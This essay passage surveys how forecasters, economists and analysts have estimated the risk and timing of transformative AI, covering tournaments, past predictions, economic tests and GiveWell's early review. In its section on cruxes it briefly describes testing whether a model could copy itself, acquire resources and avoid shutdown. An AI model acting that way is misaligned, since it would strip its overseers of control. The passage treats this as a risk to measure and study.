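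Recruitment probably raised the specialists' risk estimates. About 42% of them, compared with 9% of superforecasters, had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways of doing good and includes many people worried about AI. Of the specialists, 51% also quit, compared with 19% of superforecasters. Those who finished the months-long exercise on human extinction were presumably the ones who found the subject worthwhile.

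### Why debate moved so few people

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that specialists and superforecasters did not materially change each other's views in four months of discussion. The organizers had hoped that combining the specialists' knowledge with the superforecasters' judgment would produce a better estimate.

One possible reason is that the debate was not very good. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* (2023), the blogger Scott Alexander quoted Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster in the tournament who was more worried about AI than most. McCluskey had not noticed anyone with substantial machine learning expertise among the people he dealt with. He thought the organizers had spread the arguments too thinly over 59 questions, when a few central ones mattered most. Many superforecasters suspected that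 recent progress in AI was the same sort of hype that had led to earlier disappointments, and he failed to get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. Other participants later recalled being tired by the time the two groups met, and finding written comment threads a poor way to settle anything complicated.

Before reading the results, Alexander put the chance of extinction from AI at 33%. He accepted that the participants were not stupid and had reasonable incentives to be honest. He noticed that the superforecasters and specialists agreed where there was plenty of past data, as with global warming, but disagreed about things that had never happened. He lowered his estimate to 20–25%, and joked that in refusing to go further he was following the example of both groups, who had not changed theirs.

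### The 2023 adversarial collaboration

In April and May 2023, Rosenberg, Karger and their colleagues tested whether more time and better-prepared opponents would narrow the gap, as they should if thin debate was the problem. The test was an adversarial collaboration, a study in which people who disagree work together to find out why. It brought together 11 skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the chance of human extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament, and 11 people who were concerned about AI, mostly safety researchers and generalists who knew the field well. Staff of Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker that funded the study, recommended many of the concerned participants.

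Both groups estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as either extinction or a collapse in which the world economy stayed tiny or the population stayed below a million for at least a million years. The starting medians were 0.1% and 25%, but the organizers chose participants for their opinions, so these figures do not show what any wider population believes.

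The skeptics read background material on the case for AI risk, and most attended question sessions with experts from DeepMind, a British government research agency and Open Philanthropy. Members of the two groups met in pairs on video calls every two weeks and had to summarize each other's views. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

After eight weeks, the skeptics' median estimate had risen from 0.10% to 0.12% and the concerned group's had fallen from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. The debate accounted for little of this small change. Three of the six said they had become more hopeful because governments and the public were taking AI more seriously after OpenAI released GPT-4 that spring. The study later appeared in the journal *Risk Analysis* as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*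 (2025).

Participants could summarize the opposing arguments well, which Rosenberg and colleagues take as moderate evidence against the idea that the groups simply misunderstood each other. Karger saw no sign that 1,000 hours would have succeeded where 50 to 100 had failed. That is uncertain, and the concerned group spent much less time than the skeptics. Still, the idea that superforecasters would be alarmed if someone explained the argument properly now looks weak.

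### The questions that divided the groups

The participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their estimates for 2100. The value of a crux depends on how far the answer would move someone and on how likely each answer is. Participants and organizers came up with about 250 ideas, and participants made quick forecasts on 33 of them and longer ones on four.

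One of the best cruxes was whether METR, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that a model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. This is close to the behavior predicted in step 4 of the argument. The skeptics gave it a chance of about 1%, but said that if it happened, their estimate of catastrophe would rise from 0.1% to about 1%. That makes the expected rise only 0.009 percentage points. A negative result would reassure the concerned group, since it would mean years of progress without the feared abilities. The median pair of opponents expects the gap between their estimates to shrink from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5 when the answer is known in 2030.

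Otherwise, the groups mostly differed on what evidence would change their estimates. The skeptics would respond to lethal new technologies and to demonstrations of AI seeking power. The concerned group cared more about progress in alignment research, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. They also said a long war between major powers would change their estimates a lot, perhaps because it would speed up investment in AI.

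*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), a related project, used a different method to look for informative questions. The researchers interviewed 21 AI specialists and three superforecasters and drew 75 questions about risks from AI from the interviews, arranged so that the answer to one affects the probability of the next.

### What lay beneath the numbers

The two groups agreed on some surprising points. The median skeptic put the chance that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100 at 90%, and the median concerned participant put it at 88%. The skeptics also saw a 30% chance, and the concerned group a 40% chance, that the next thousand years would bring one of a set of severe outcomes, which included extinction, the loss of half the population and a collapse in human well-being.

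The concerned and skeptical participants differed mainly over timing. They were asked when AI would displace humans as the main force deciding what happens, with as much power over people as people have over other species. The median answer was 2045 among the concerned participants and 2450 among the skeptics. A skeptic who gives that date expects people to have several centuries to notice and correct problems.

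Besides dates, the two groups disagreed about whether AI systems would often develop goals that lead to extinction, whether killing every human would remain difficult, and how well society would respond. When the organizers lowered the threshold to the death of more than 60% of humanity within five years, the medians were still 32% and 1%.

Rosenberg and colleagues found that different habits of reasoning underlay these disagreements. The skeptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. They distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps and wanted to see dangerous behavior demonstrated. The concerned participants started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been fatal for others, as when humans spread and many large mammals died out. They were more willing than the skeptics to give weight to a chain of reasoning.

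Each starting point has some merit. Slow change is the safer prediction for most technologies in most decades. But a forecaster who never expects drastic change will miss every drastic change that occurs, and many large mammals had also survived for a long time before they went extinct. A forecasting question that resolves in 2030 can't settle which comparison is right.

The label "skeptic" can be misleading, because many in that group considered their own risk estimates worryingly high. One wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk."

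### Checking the forecasts in 2025

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* summarizes the results for the 38 tournament questions that had answers by mid-2025. Superforecasters and specialists forecasting in their own fields were about equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Superforecasters and specialists both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public.

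Both groups also underestimated how fast AI would progress, the superforecasters more so. The organizers had asked how well AI models would score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems; MMLU, which covers many academic subjects; and QuALITY, which tests comprehension of long passages. They had also asked when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The table gives the average probability each group assigned to what actually happened.

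| Outcome | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in climate technology, where the specialists were further off. The specialists' median forecast for the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 per kilogram and the superforecasters' was $4.50, but the actual price was $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and specialists expected 0.60 million, but the machines captured 0.01 million. The specialists' greater optimism about technology made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate, which is a large part of why the two groups were about equally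 accurate overall.

Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other continuing the current trend. The median forecast did much better than the typical individual. There was weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule. The institute points out that many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen, or quantities that move slowly. A no-change rule does well on such questions but badly on the kind of event that the argument about AI predicts. For example, it would have given AI no chance of winning an Olympiad gold.

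### What this means for the 0.38%

Among all participants, the correlation between accuracy on the 38 short-range questions and beliefs about long-run risks was close to zero, so accurate forecasters were about as likely to be worried as inaccurate ones. The superforecasters' short-range record therefore does not yet give special reason to trust their long-range estimate of 0.38%, but this result doesn't support 3% either.

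The misses on AI matter more because they bear directly on AI risk. Superforecasters underestimated how fast AI would improve, so an estimate of risk that depends partly on slow progress should probably go up, though it is hard to say how far. The superforecasters' conditional answers imply that being certain of AGI by 2070 would raise their median probability of extinction by 2100 to only about 1%. But AGI by 2030 would leave 70 years before 2100, rather than the 30 left after 2070. Forecasters who had been this wrong about speed might also reconsider what they believed about the later steps in the argument for catastrophe. However, all four AI questions measure much the same trend over much the same few years, so the misses are not four independent failures.

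Test scores are also weak evidence of whether a capable machine would resist control or could kill everyone, which are the main points of disagreement. Some people who follow the subject did change their minds as AI improved. Alexander noted that the estimated chance of an AI catastrophe on the forecasting site Metaculus rose from 6% to 15% in the year after summer 2022. The skeptics in the 2023 study saw the same events and hardly changed their estimates.

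Humanity's survival to 2100 would not settle which forecast was better. A forecaster who gave extinction a 0.38% chance would get a Brier score of about 0.00001, and one who gave it 3% would get 0.0009, both excellent scores. Survival would favor the 0.38% forecast over the 3% one by a factor of only 1.03. Evidence that could separate the two views has to come from intermediate steps, such as what AI systems turn out to be able to do and whether they behave as their designers intend.

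### Newer panels

The institute has since moved from a single tournament to regular questioning. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, planned to run for three years, collects monthly forecasts from computer scientists, economists, people in the technology industry, superforecasters and members of the public. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the aim is to learn what these groups believe about AI and why. In the first results, published in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, experts expected major effects on society by 2040 but disagreed widely about how fast they would come. The institute later revised that report after a reader showed that it had misdescribed a question asking panelists to predict a later judgment by the panel itself. Such questions are easy to mistake for questions about what will happen.

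Later rounds return to parts of the argument. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* deals with AI that speeds up AI research, the mechanism behind an intelligence explosion. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes the eighth round, in 2026, which was the first to repeat a question from round one, on AI's effect on society by 2040. Repeating a question lets the institute see whether people change their minds as AI changes.

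In the ninth round, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, respondents answered questions about a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population, both from any source and directly from AI. The threshold is the same as in the 2022 tournament, but the respondents were different people and did not spend months debating in teams, as the tournament's participants had.

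The next batch of tournament questions resolves in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance, and specialists gave it 9%.

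## Past predictions and economic data

Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 yet, but people have been predicting when human-level machines will arrive since 1950, and many of the predicted dates have passed. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) reviews these predictions. Stuart Armstrong worked at the Future of Humanity Institute and Kaj Sotala at the Singularity Institute, where two researchers had collected 257 published predictions about AI. Of these, 95 included an estimate of when human-level AI would arrive.

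Armstrong reduced each of the 95 predictions to a single year. If the source gave a range, he used the midpoint, and if it gave a year with a 50% chance, he used that year. He counted a poll as one prediction, at the median answer. Some people had dated only a partial AI or only a superintelligence, and he didn't adjust those dates because the two kinds were about equally common. For phrases like "within thirty years", he had to guess whether the writer meant a range or a deadline.

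The predicted dates varied widely, and experts often differed by fifty years. Armstrong and Sotala also tested the standing joke that researchers expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying. They found that this was false. Of the 55 predictions for which they could estimate the predictor's lifespan, only 12 fell within five years of the expected death.

The second joke is that AI is always about twenty years away, which is close enough to make the work seem relevant but too far off for anyone to be proved wrong in mid-career. The data gave this some support. Of the 62 predictions labeled as expert, 21 (34%) put AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the other 33 (39%). The 15 predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that no one's expertise improved predictions of when human-level AI would arrive.

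### The spreadsheet error

That conclusion rested partly on a mistake. In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, Grace (2016) noticed that the public dataset had no column identifying experts. Armstrong and Sotala had instead used a column recording how each person arrived at a date, and treated "expert authority", one of its eight possible entries, as the mark of an expert. That entry seems to have meant an expert's bare intuition or a layperson's reliance on experts. Experts who gave reasons were therefore counted as non-experts, and five people, including I. J. Good and the futurist Ray Kurzweil, appeared in both groups. Sotala (2016) confirmed the error in a post with the same title and pointed out that Grace could find it only because the data were public.

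Grace did not have time to reclassify everyone, but Armstrong supplied a new breakdown by occupation.

| Group | AI in 10–25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers on artificial general intelligence | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other people | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

People trying to build general AI were the most optimistic, and people with no connection to the field were the most doubtful. Every group except the last favored dates 10 to 25 years ahead, although Armstrong called the data incredibly sparse.

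The corrected figures cannot show which group was right, and published predictions may run early anyway. AI Impacts judged them less reliable than many kinds of prediction, though still potentially fairly informative. It thought that people optimistic about AI progress were plausibly more likely to become experts, and that optimistic predictions were plausibly more likely to be published. Donald Michie's 1972 poll of computer scientists shows how much such bias can matter. Most respondents did not expect human-level AI by 2014. The poll covered roughly ten times as many people as the well-known public predictions from before 1980, but it is only one of the 95 entries in Armstrong and Sotala's dataset.

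The joke that AI is always twenty years away is also weaker evidence against current forecasts than it seems. Someone who always predicted AI in twenty years would be badly wrong in 1965 but might be about right in 2010. A bad record is a reason to widen the range of dates in both directions, not to push every date later, as skeptics have often done.

### When experts are reliable

Armstrong and Sotala summarized psychologists' findings on which experts deserve trust. Experts tend to do well when similar cases recur, when what they are judging doesn't change much, when they can break the problem into parts and, above all, when they quickly learn whether they were right. A weather forecaster makes hundreds of forecasts a year and learns by the next day whether it rained. Someone who predicts when human-level AI will arrive makes the prediction once or twice, about a machine that has never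 existed, and may retire before the predicted date.

Armstrong and Sotala found that only one condition clearly favored the forecasters, namely that people expect and forgive errors. Deep disagreement among experts is also a bad sign, because if two people with the same training reach opposite answers, the training probably did not produce the answers.

Armstrong and Sotala's most useful distinction is between grind and insight. People can estimate grind, meaning work that needs a known quantity of labor and money, fairly well; release dates for video games are usually too optimistic but rarely absurd. Insight is much harder to date. Many predictions of the time assumed that AI would arrive once computers matched the brain's processing speed, which treats the whole problem as grind without justification. As an example of insight, Armstrong and Sotala chose the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture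 about prime numbers from 1859, and took its age as a hint that a solution was not imminent. It was proved with AI in November 2026, only fourteen years later. This makes the distinction less clear, because machines can now supply some of the insight.

An expert can improve the conditions for a good forecast by splitting the question up, building a model, or making interim predictions that can soon be checked. AI forecasters have more opportunity to do this than they did in 2012 because new test results arrive every month. The superforecasters' errors in predicting AI progress in the 2022 tournament are an example of this feedback.

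### The 2012–13 dates, seen from late 2026

Müller and Bostrom asked respondents by what year there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) existed, assuming science continued without major disruption. The median answers were 2022, 2040 and 2075. A straight line between the first two gives about a 20% chance by the end of 2026.

By then, AI agents often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They wrote most of the code at the leading AI companies, did a growing share of the research there, and had settled some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Few of the 2012 respondents probably expected AI to solve such problems before machines could do most ordinary jobs.

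But HLMI has to cover most human professions, and many of those are mostly physical work or looking after people. The economy does not yet look like one in which machines could do most jobs. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports 7.5 million unfilled American jobs in September 2026, slightly more than the month before. This is weak evidence, because HLMI is defined by what machines can do, and employers may be slow to use them. If the definition covered only work done at a computer, the argument would be much closer.

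If a 10% date passes without HLMI, the forecast was not necessarily wrong, because respondents gave a 90% chance of that happening. As of late 2026, nothing has shown that the 2040 median was too early, and the speed of recent progress suggests that it may be too late. This is a better result than one would expect given the poor conditions for expert judgment, but it is a single case, and most of the answers came from people who thought about AI for a living.

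### Hanson and Yudkowsky's dispute

Much of Hanson and Yudkowsky's 2008 debate was about what experts without a track record should reason from. They disagreed especially over whether a single project could go from obscurity to dominating the world within weeks or less.

Hanson started from economic history. He estimated that the human economy doubled about every quarter of a million years among foragers, about every thousand years among farmers, and about every fifteen years in the industrial era. Each change of era multiplied the growth rate by between 60 and 250. If another change of similar size is due, the economy would then double about every three weeks to three months. Hanson expected this growth to happen across a whole economy, as before. The first farmers and the first industrialists gained a lot from their head start but never took over everything, because others copied them,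 traded with them and caught up. He also thought minds were made of many small improvements that no single team was likely to find by itself.

His strongest point was that economists have checked ideas about innovation and growth against many cases, while the concepts in Yudkowsky's account of self-improvement had not been tested in this way. An untested theory does not deserve much confidence when it makes an extreme prediction.

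Yudkowsky replied that the past cases all lacked the crucial factor of minds that could improve their own design. Farming and industry changed what people did but not the design of the human brain, so the minds doing the inventing never got better at inventing. A machine that could redesign itself would use each improvement to make further ones. Comparisons with past projects work well for the next project of the same kind, but he doubted that they worked for the first of a new kind.

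His best evidence was human evolution. Human ancestors went from roughly an ape's abilities to language and science in a few million years, a short time for evolution, through ordinary natural selection and with a brain that grew about three times larger. Improving a mind apparently did not get steeply harder near the human level. Hanson could fairly answer that this was also a comparison with the past, and was based on only one case.

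Hanson's method has a similar weakness, since three eras are too few to generalize from. Armstrong and Sotala asked whether his model would still hold if history had gone slightly differently. If some accident helped cause the industrial revolution, a model that treats the timing as regular must also assume that the accident was inevitable or didn't matter. They concluded that Hanson's model conflicted with many plausible beliefs about how societies develop. By contrast, Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of components on a chip, mostly needed a market economy and no great disaster.

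The longer record is also ambiguous about future growth. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Davidson (2021) observed that world economic growth has accelerated greatly over 10,000 years, while income per person in the leading countries has grown at a constant rate for 150 years. Whether to expect explosive growth therefore depends on which trend one extrapolates.

Eighteen years later, some evidence supports each man's view. Several companies have models of similar strength, and rivals match a new model within months, as Hanson would have expected. But AI now helps to design its successors, the feedback Yudkowsky thought decisive, and nobody yet knows how strong that feedback will become.

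### Nordhaus's tests

The economist William Nordhaus, who later won a Nobel prize for his work on climate change, looked in ordinary economic statistics for signs of an explosion. He circulated a first draft of *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* in September 2015. In the revised version, Nordhaus (2017) defined the singularity as the time when economic growth passes 20% a year.

His central idea is that fast-improving computers do not by themselves speed up an economy. People need goods other than software, and producing them also takes labor, energy and materials. The effect on growth depends on how easily information technology can replace those other inputs, which economists measure by the elasticity of substitution. An elasticity of 1.25 means that when computing becomes 1% cheaper relative to labor, firms raise their use of computing relative to labor by 1.25%. A growing share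 of their spending then goes to the input that is improving fastest. With an elasticity below 1, that share shrinks, and the inputs that improve slowly limit growth however good computers get.

In symbols, the growth of output is

g(Y) = α[g(A) + g(K)] + (1 − α)g(L),

where K is the stock of information capital, A is its quality, L is labor and α is capital's share of income. Suppose labor is constant and quality improves by 10% a year. That improvement adds 4 percentage points to growth when α is 0.4 and 8 points when α is 0.8. Faster growth also pays for more capital, which raises g(K), so growth itself accelerates. In a simulation with an elasticity of 1.25, Nordhaus found that growth "goes off the charts after about 70 years". Wages soar as well, even though labor's share of income falls toward nothing.

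A real economy heading that way should leave traces, and he looked for six of them in American data.

| What Nordhaus tracked | Sign of a coming singularity | Result | Implied date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitution between capital and labor | Elasticity above 1 | Ambiguous, near 1 | None |
| Productivity growth | Rising | Negative | None |
| Capital's share of national income | Rising toward 100% | Positive | About 2100, give or take 20 years |
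| Capital stock relative to output | Rising ever faster | Negative | None |
| Information capital's share of all capital | Rising toward 100% | Positive | More than 100 years away |
| Productivity outside information technology | Rising, which would reveal gains that official figures miss | Negative | None |

Productivity growth clearly failed the test, since it peaked in the 1950s and had slowed to about 1% a year between 2000 and 2014. The date of 2100 comes from a straight-line projection. In the simulation, growth passes 20% a year at about the time that capital's share reaches 80%. The actual share was around 40% and rising by 0.47 percentage points a year, so at that rate it needed another 85 years or so. This method is awkward here because the hypothesis being tested is that the rise will speed up.

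The first draft of Nordhaus's paper used a slightly different list of tests. According to a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Are we approaching the singularity?*, it included the price of capital goods and the growth of wages, and both tests came out negative. Nordhaus (2021) still concluded in the final paper, published in *American Economic Journal: Macroeconomics*, that the singularity was not near.

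Nordhaus's tests are a fair check on a gradual takeover of the economy by AI, which many economists would expect to come first, but they provide little evidence about a sudden one. In his model, technology improves at the same pace forever and growth accelerates only because firms use more of it, as Hanson pointed out in his post *Failed Singularity Model*. No machine in the model designs a better machine, so the tests could all come out negative the year before an intelligence explosion of the kind Good described. Nordhaus was aware of the difference, and wrote that with superintelligence "the task of automating tasks is taken over by task-automating machines".

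One commenter in the forum discussion considered Nordhaus's tests real evidence against an early singularity, and put the probability of a singularity by 2100 below 50% on economic arguments alone. The commenter also noted that Nordhaus used fairly little data from a fairly short period.

### The same tests with newer data

American productivity growth has improved since Nordhaus wrote. The Tribune reports that output per hour in nonfarm businesses grew by 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026. It has grown by 2.2% a year since late 2019, compared with 1.5% a year between 2007 and 2019. According to newmoney's *ΗΠΑ* (2026), a Greek report on the same official release, 2.2% is also the average since 1947. The recent growth therefore looks like a return to normal. Growth also slowed from 3.2% in 2024 to 2.3% in 2025, according to the revised figures in Parkiet's *W USA zmniejsza się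 presja inflacyjna związana z płacami* (2026).

Economists disagree about whether AI is behind the recovery in productivity. In Fortune (2026), Stephen Brown of the consultancy Capital Economics argued that AI was making a large contribution, since output in information and communication industries had risen while employment there fell. CSIS, a Washington think tank, takes the opposite view in *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*. Productivity is output divided by hours worked, so it can rise because firms produce more or because they use fewer hours. In the computer boom of the 1990s, rising output drove the gains from the start, while the recent gains came with falling hours, as in the recession year of 2009.

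The official revisions support part of that case. In March 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) raised its estimates of recent productivity growth because it had lowered its count of hours worked while leaving its output estimates unchanged. The latest year fits less well, because output rose by 2.3% and hours rose by 0.2%.

Labor's share of output fell to 53.0% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947, so capital's share is still rising. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* keeps three of Nordhaus's six indicators and adds nine others, such as interest rates and electricity generation. In July 2026, six of the twelve were neutral and four gave mild evidence of a transformation. Capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets gave strong evidence.

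"Strong" is misleading for these two because the lab compares recent values with the 2010 level, so an old trend that continues will eventually count as strong evidence. Growth in output and in productivity showed no break, and the lab saw "no decisive evidence of transformation at present". It also dropped Nordhaus's test of capital relative to output, arguing that the ratio might well fall in an economy run by machines because each machine would produce more. One of his three negative results may therefore never have been evidence against a singularity.

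Income and investment are shifting toward machines, but the expected growth has not followed. Nordhaus found the same pattern a decade earlier.

Large technology firms are investing as if they expect AI to raise productivity sharply. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter examine the capital spending of the five largest American technology firms, which was $380 billion in 2025 and is forecast to be about twice that in 2026. They reason that firms would risk bankruptcy by spending this much unless they expected profits to match, and calculate that the spending makes sense if a boom would multiply productivity in the AI sector by about 2.7. This estimate reflects what the firms expect, and firms have been wrong together before. But expectations can be measured before a change begins, whereas productivity figures can show it only afterwards.

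### Doubt about the argument itself

Nordhaus, Hanson and Yudkowsky each had an argument, and an argument can be wrong in ways its author does not suspect. Bostrom's point that the chance of a mistake can outweigh a very small estimate has an exact form. In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), all at the Future of Humanity Institute, started from the fact that a risk report gives the chance of a disaster *if the report's reasoning is sound*. Let X be the disaster and A the statement that the argument is sound. Then

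P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A).

The report gives only P(X|A), the probability of disaster if the argument is sound. The reader has to estimate the probability that the argument is unsound, and the probability of disaster in that case.

Ord and colleagues examined how the chance of a mistake in an argument affects risk estimates for particle colliders. Some people feared that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider on Long Island might produce "strange matter" that would convert the whole Earth into strange matter. Physicists answered that cosmic rays have caused similar collisions for billions of years without destroying the Moon or stars. An influential analysis along these lines put the risk below two in a billion per year of operation. The analysis had about 30 steps. If each had a one in 10,000 chance of a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake was about 0.3%, more than a million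 times the estimated risk.

In 2005, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap in this reassurance. People could only ever find themselves on a planet that had survived, however rare such planets were, so the Earth's survival was weaker evidence of safety than it looked. The safety case had relied on a flawed argument for the collider's first five years, though their corrected estimate of the risk was still less than one in a trillion a year.

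The worry about the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva was black holes. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ at the 2008 Oxford conference where Sandberg and Bostrom handed out their questionnaire. Even if the chance of a flaw in the physics were one in a million, and the chance of disaster given a flaw were also one in a million, the total would be 10⁻¹², which is 10²⁸ times larger. Mangano's figure assumes the physics is right, so it means very little as an estimate of the risk.

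Ord and colleagues supposed that society would accept 1,000 expected deaths from the experiment. With 6.5 billion people alive, the probability of disaster would have to stay below about 1.5 in 10 million. If the safety argument had a one in 10,000 chance of being unsound, the probability of disaster given that it was unsound would have to be under 0.15%. They said that nobody had given a reason for thinking it was that low, though they did not claim that it was higher.

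As evidence that good arguments can fail, they estimated from medical journals that between one in 1,000 and one in 100 papers would deserve retraction under close scrutiny. They also separated three things that can go wrong: the theory, the model built from it, and the calculation. Lord Kelvin's estimate of the age of the Earth was far too low because the theory he used was missing radioactivity, which nobody yet knew about. The American nuclear test Castle Bravo in 1954 exploded with 15 megatons instead of the expected 4 to 8 because the designers' model left out a reaction involving lithium-7. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because of a calculation error, a mix-up between imperial and metric units.

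Doubt about an argument raises a tiny probability estimate, since almost any other number is higher. Ord and colleagues noted that it also lowers a very high estimate, since almost any other number is lower. The probabilities claimed in the AI debate are "very far from tiny", according to *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), an essay on public risk assessment, so doubt can move them in either direction. The table compares two invented cases with the collider-style example from *Probing the Improbable*.

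| Case | P(X given A) | P(A) | P(X given not A) | P(X) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety report on an experiment | One in a billion | 99.9% | 0.1% | About one in a million |
| Person convinced by the case for AI catastrophe | 90% | 50% | 5% | 47.5% |
| Person convinced that AI will stay under control | 0.01% | 90% | 5% | 0.51% |

In the second row, A is the five-step argument for catastrophe. The 5% in the second-to-last case allows for disasters that could happen even if the argument is unsound, such as people using AI to build weapons. Doubt about the argument roughly halves this person's estimate. In the third row, A is an argument that machines will remain controllable, and a 10% doubt about it multiplies the estimate by about 50. The two people's estimates start 9,000-fold apart and end about 90-fold apart.

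The median superforecaster put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, compared with 3% for the AI specialists. If each side gave a 10% chance that its own reasoning was faulty and the other side's number was correct, the superforecaster's estimate would rise to 0.64% and the specialists' would fall to 2.74%. Both would move by 0.26 percentage points, which would raise the lower estimate by about 70% and reduce the higher one by about 9%.

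The formula's main weakness is P(X|not A), the probability of X if the argument fails. Ord and colleagues admitted that almost nobody has any idea what this number should be for the collider. In the table's third row, it accounts for nearly all of the total. Changing it from 5% to 20% raises the total to 2%, and changing it to 0.1% lowers the total to 0.02%. People can get the result they want by choosing this number, so anyone who invokes "model uncertainty" to raise or lower an estimate of AI risk should have to say what they think happens if the argument fails, and why.

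More arguments help if they are independent. The safety case for the Large Hadron Collider had three layers. Any black holes it made should evaporate at once. If they didn't, they should keep an electric charge, in which case cosmic rays would already have made equally dangerous ones. If that failed too, the long lives of dense stars showed that any such black hole would grow too slowly to matter. There was danger only if all three arguments were wrong. The five-step case for AI catastrophe, by contrast, fails if any one step does. This helps the skeptic less when the reasons for doubting different steps are related. Someone who expected machines to improve slowly, and also expected people to have plenty of time to correct them, relied on the same judgment twice.

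## GiveWell's review of the Singularity Institute

The charity evaluator GiveWell had to tell donors whether to fund the Singularity Institute, which was arguing that AI could cause a catastrophe, while people who answered surveys or entered tournaments only had to give an estimate. Holden Karnofsky, a former hedge fund analyst with no background in AI, founded GiveWell with Elie Hassenfeld in 2007. He left one of the fullest records of how an outside expert judged the argument. Over nine years he published interview notes, a long explanation of why GiveWell would not recommend the institute, and finally an account of why he had changed his mind.

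### Interest without endorsement

Karnofsky first heard about the Singularity Institute in 2007, from people who later joined the effective altruism movement. He recalled in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* (2016) that he had accepted much of what they told him. Extremely powerful AI seemed possible, it could change society enormously, and he saw no particular reason to assume that its goals would match human values. But he felt unqualified to judge whether the institute's work mattered, so he looked at who endorsed it and found hardly anyone with relevant credentials. He had also gathered that the staff thought they might build AGI themselves, well ahead of everyone else, which lowered his opinion of their judgment.

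GiveWell looked for charities with proven, cost-effective programs, and research on future machines could not meet that standard. Readers kept asking about the institute anyway, and Karnofsky answered them in a short post, GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (June 2010). He wrote that AI carried enormous risks and benefits and that it was a shame so many people laughed it off, but he did not think the institute was a strong opportunity for donors. He intended to learn more and might change his mind in either direction.

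In the comments he added that the arguments he heard for existential-risk charities were troublingly "non-contingent". They would sound equally good whatever the facts about the world, the project or the people running it, so a donor could not use them to tell a good project from a bad one.

### The interviews of 2011

In February 2011 Karnofsky interviewed Jasen Murray and others at the institute, which was then spending about $500,000 a year. They had no immediate plans for using more money, so Karnofsky mostly explained what would impress him. He thought people with rare insight into intelligence should be able to turn it into patents, publications or products such as translation software. The staff replied that they were trying to publish in academic journals, but that releasing knowledge useful for building AGI could hasten the danger they wanted to prevent. Their answer was consistent,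 but it left outsiders with few ways to judge their ability.

The staff mentioned Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Tallinn had spent several days in the San Francisco Bay Area looking for someone with a good rebuttal to the institute's ideas, found nobody, and became a donor. Karnofsky phoned him in May, and Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, joined the call. Karnofsky and Tallinn then argued by email until late June.

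Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), in *Phone conversation, 5/10/11*, disagreed less about when AGI might arrive than about whether anyone could usefully prepare for it. Tallinn gave AGI at least a 10% chance of arriving within two decades, which Karnofsky did not find unreasonable. Tallinn put the chance of people dying in an AGI disaster in double digits, and compared the institute's research to searching for a cure for one's own terminal disease. Karnofsky compared the research to designing Facebook before the Internet existed. Amodei doubted the picture of a bomb that needed defusing, since there might be no bomb, or the steps meant to defuse it might set it off.

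### The refusal of May 2012

In May 2012, Karnofsky wrote a long post explaining why GiveWell would not recommend the institute. He published it on LessWrong, a discussion site where many of the institute's supporters wrote. His colleagues agreed with the conclusion, but he took sole responsibility for the arguments. He promised to read up to 50,000 words of official reply. The institute sent about 14,000, mostly by Yudkowsky and its executive director, Luke Muehlhauser.

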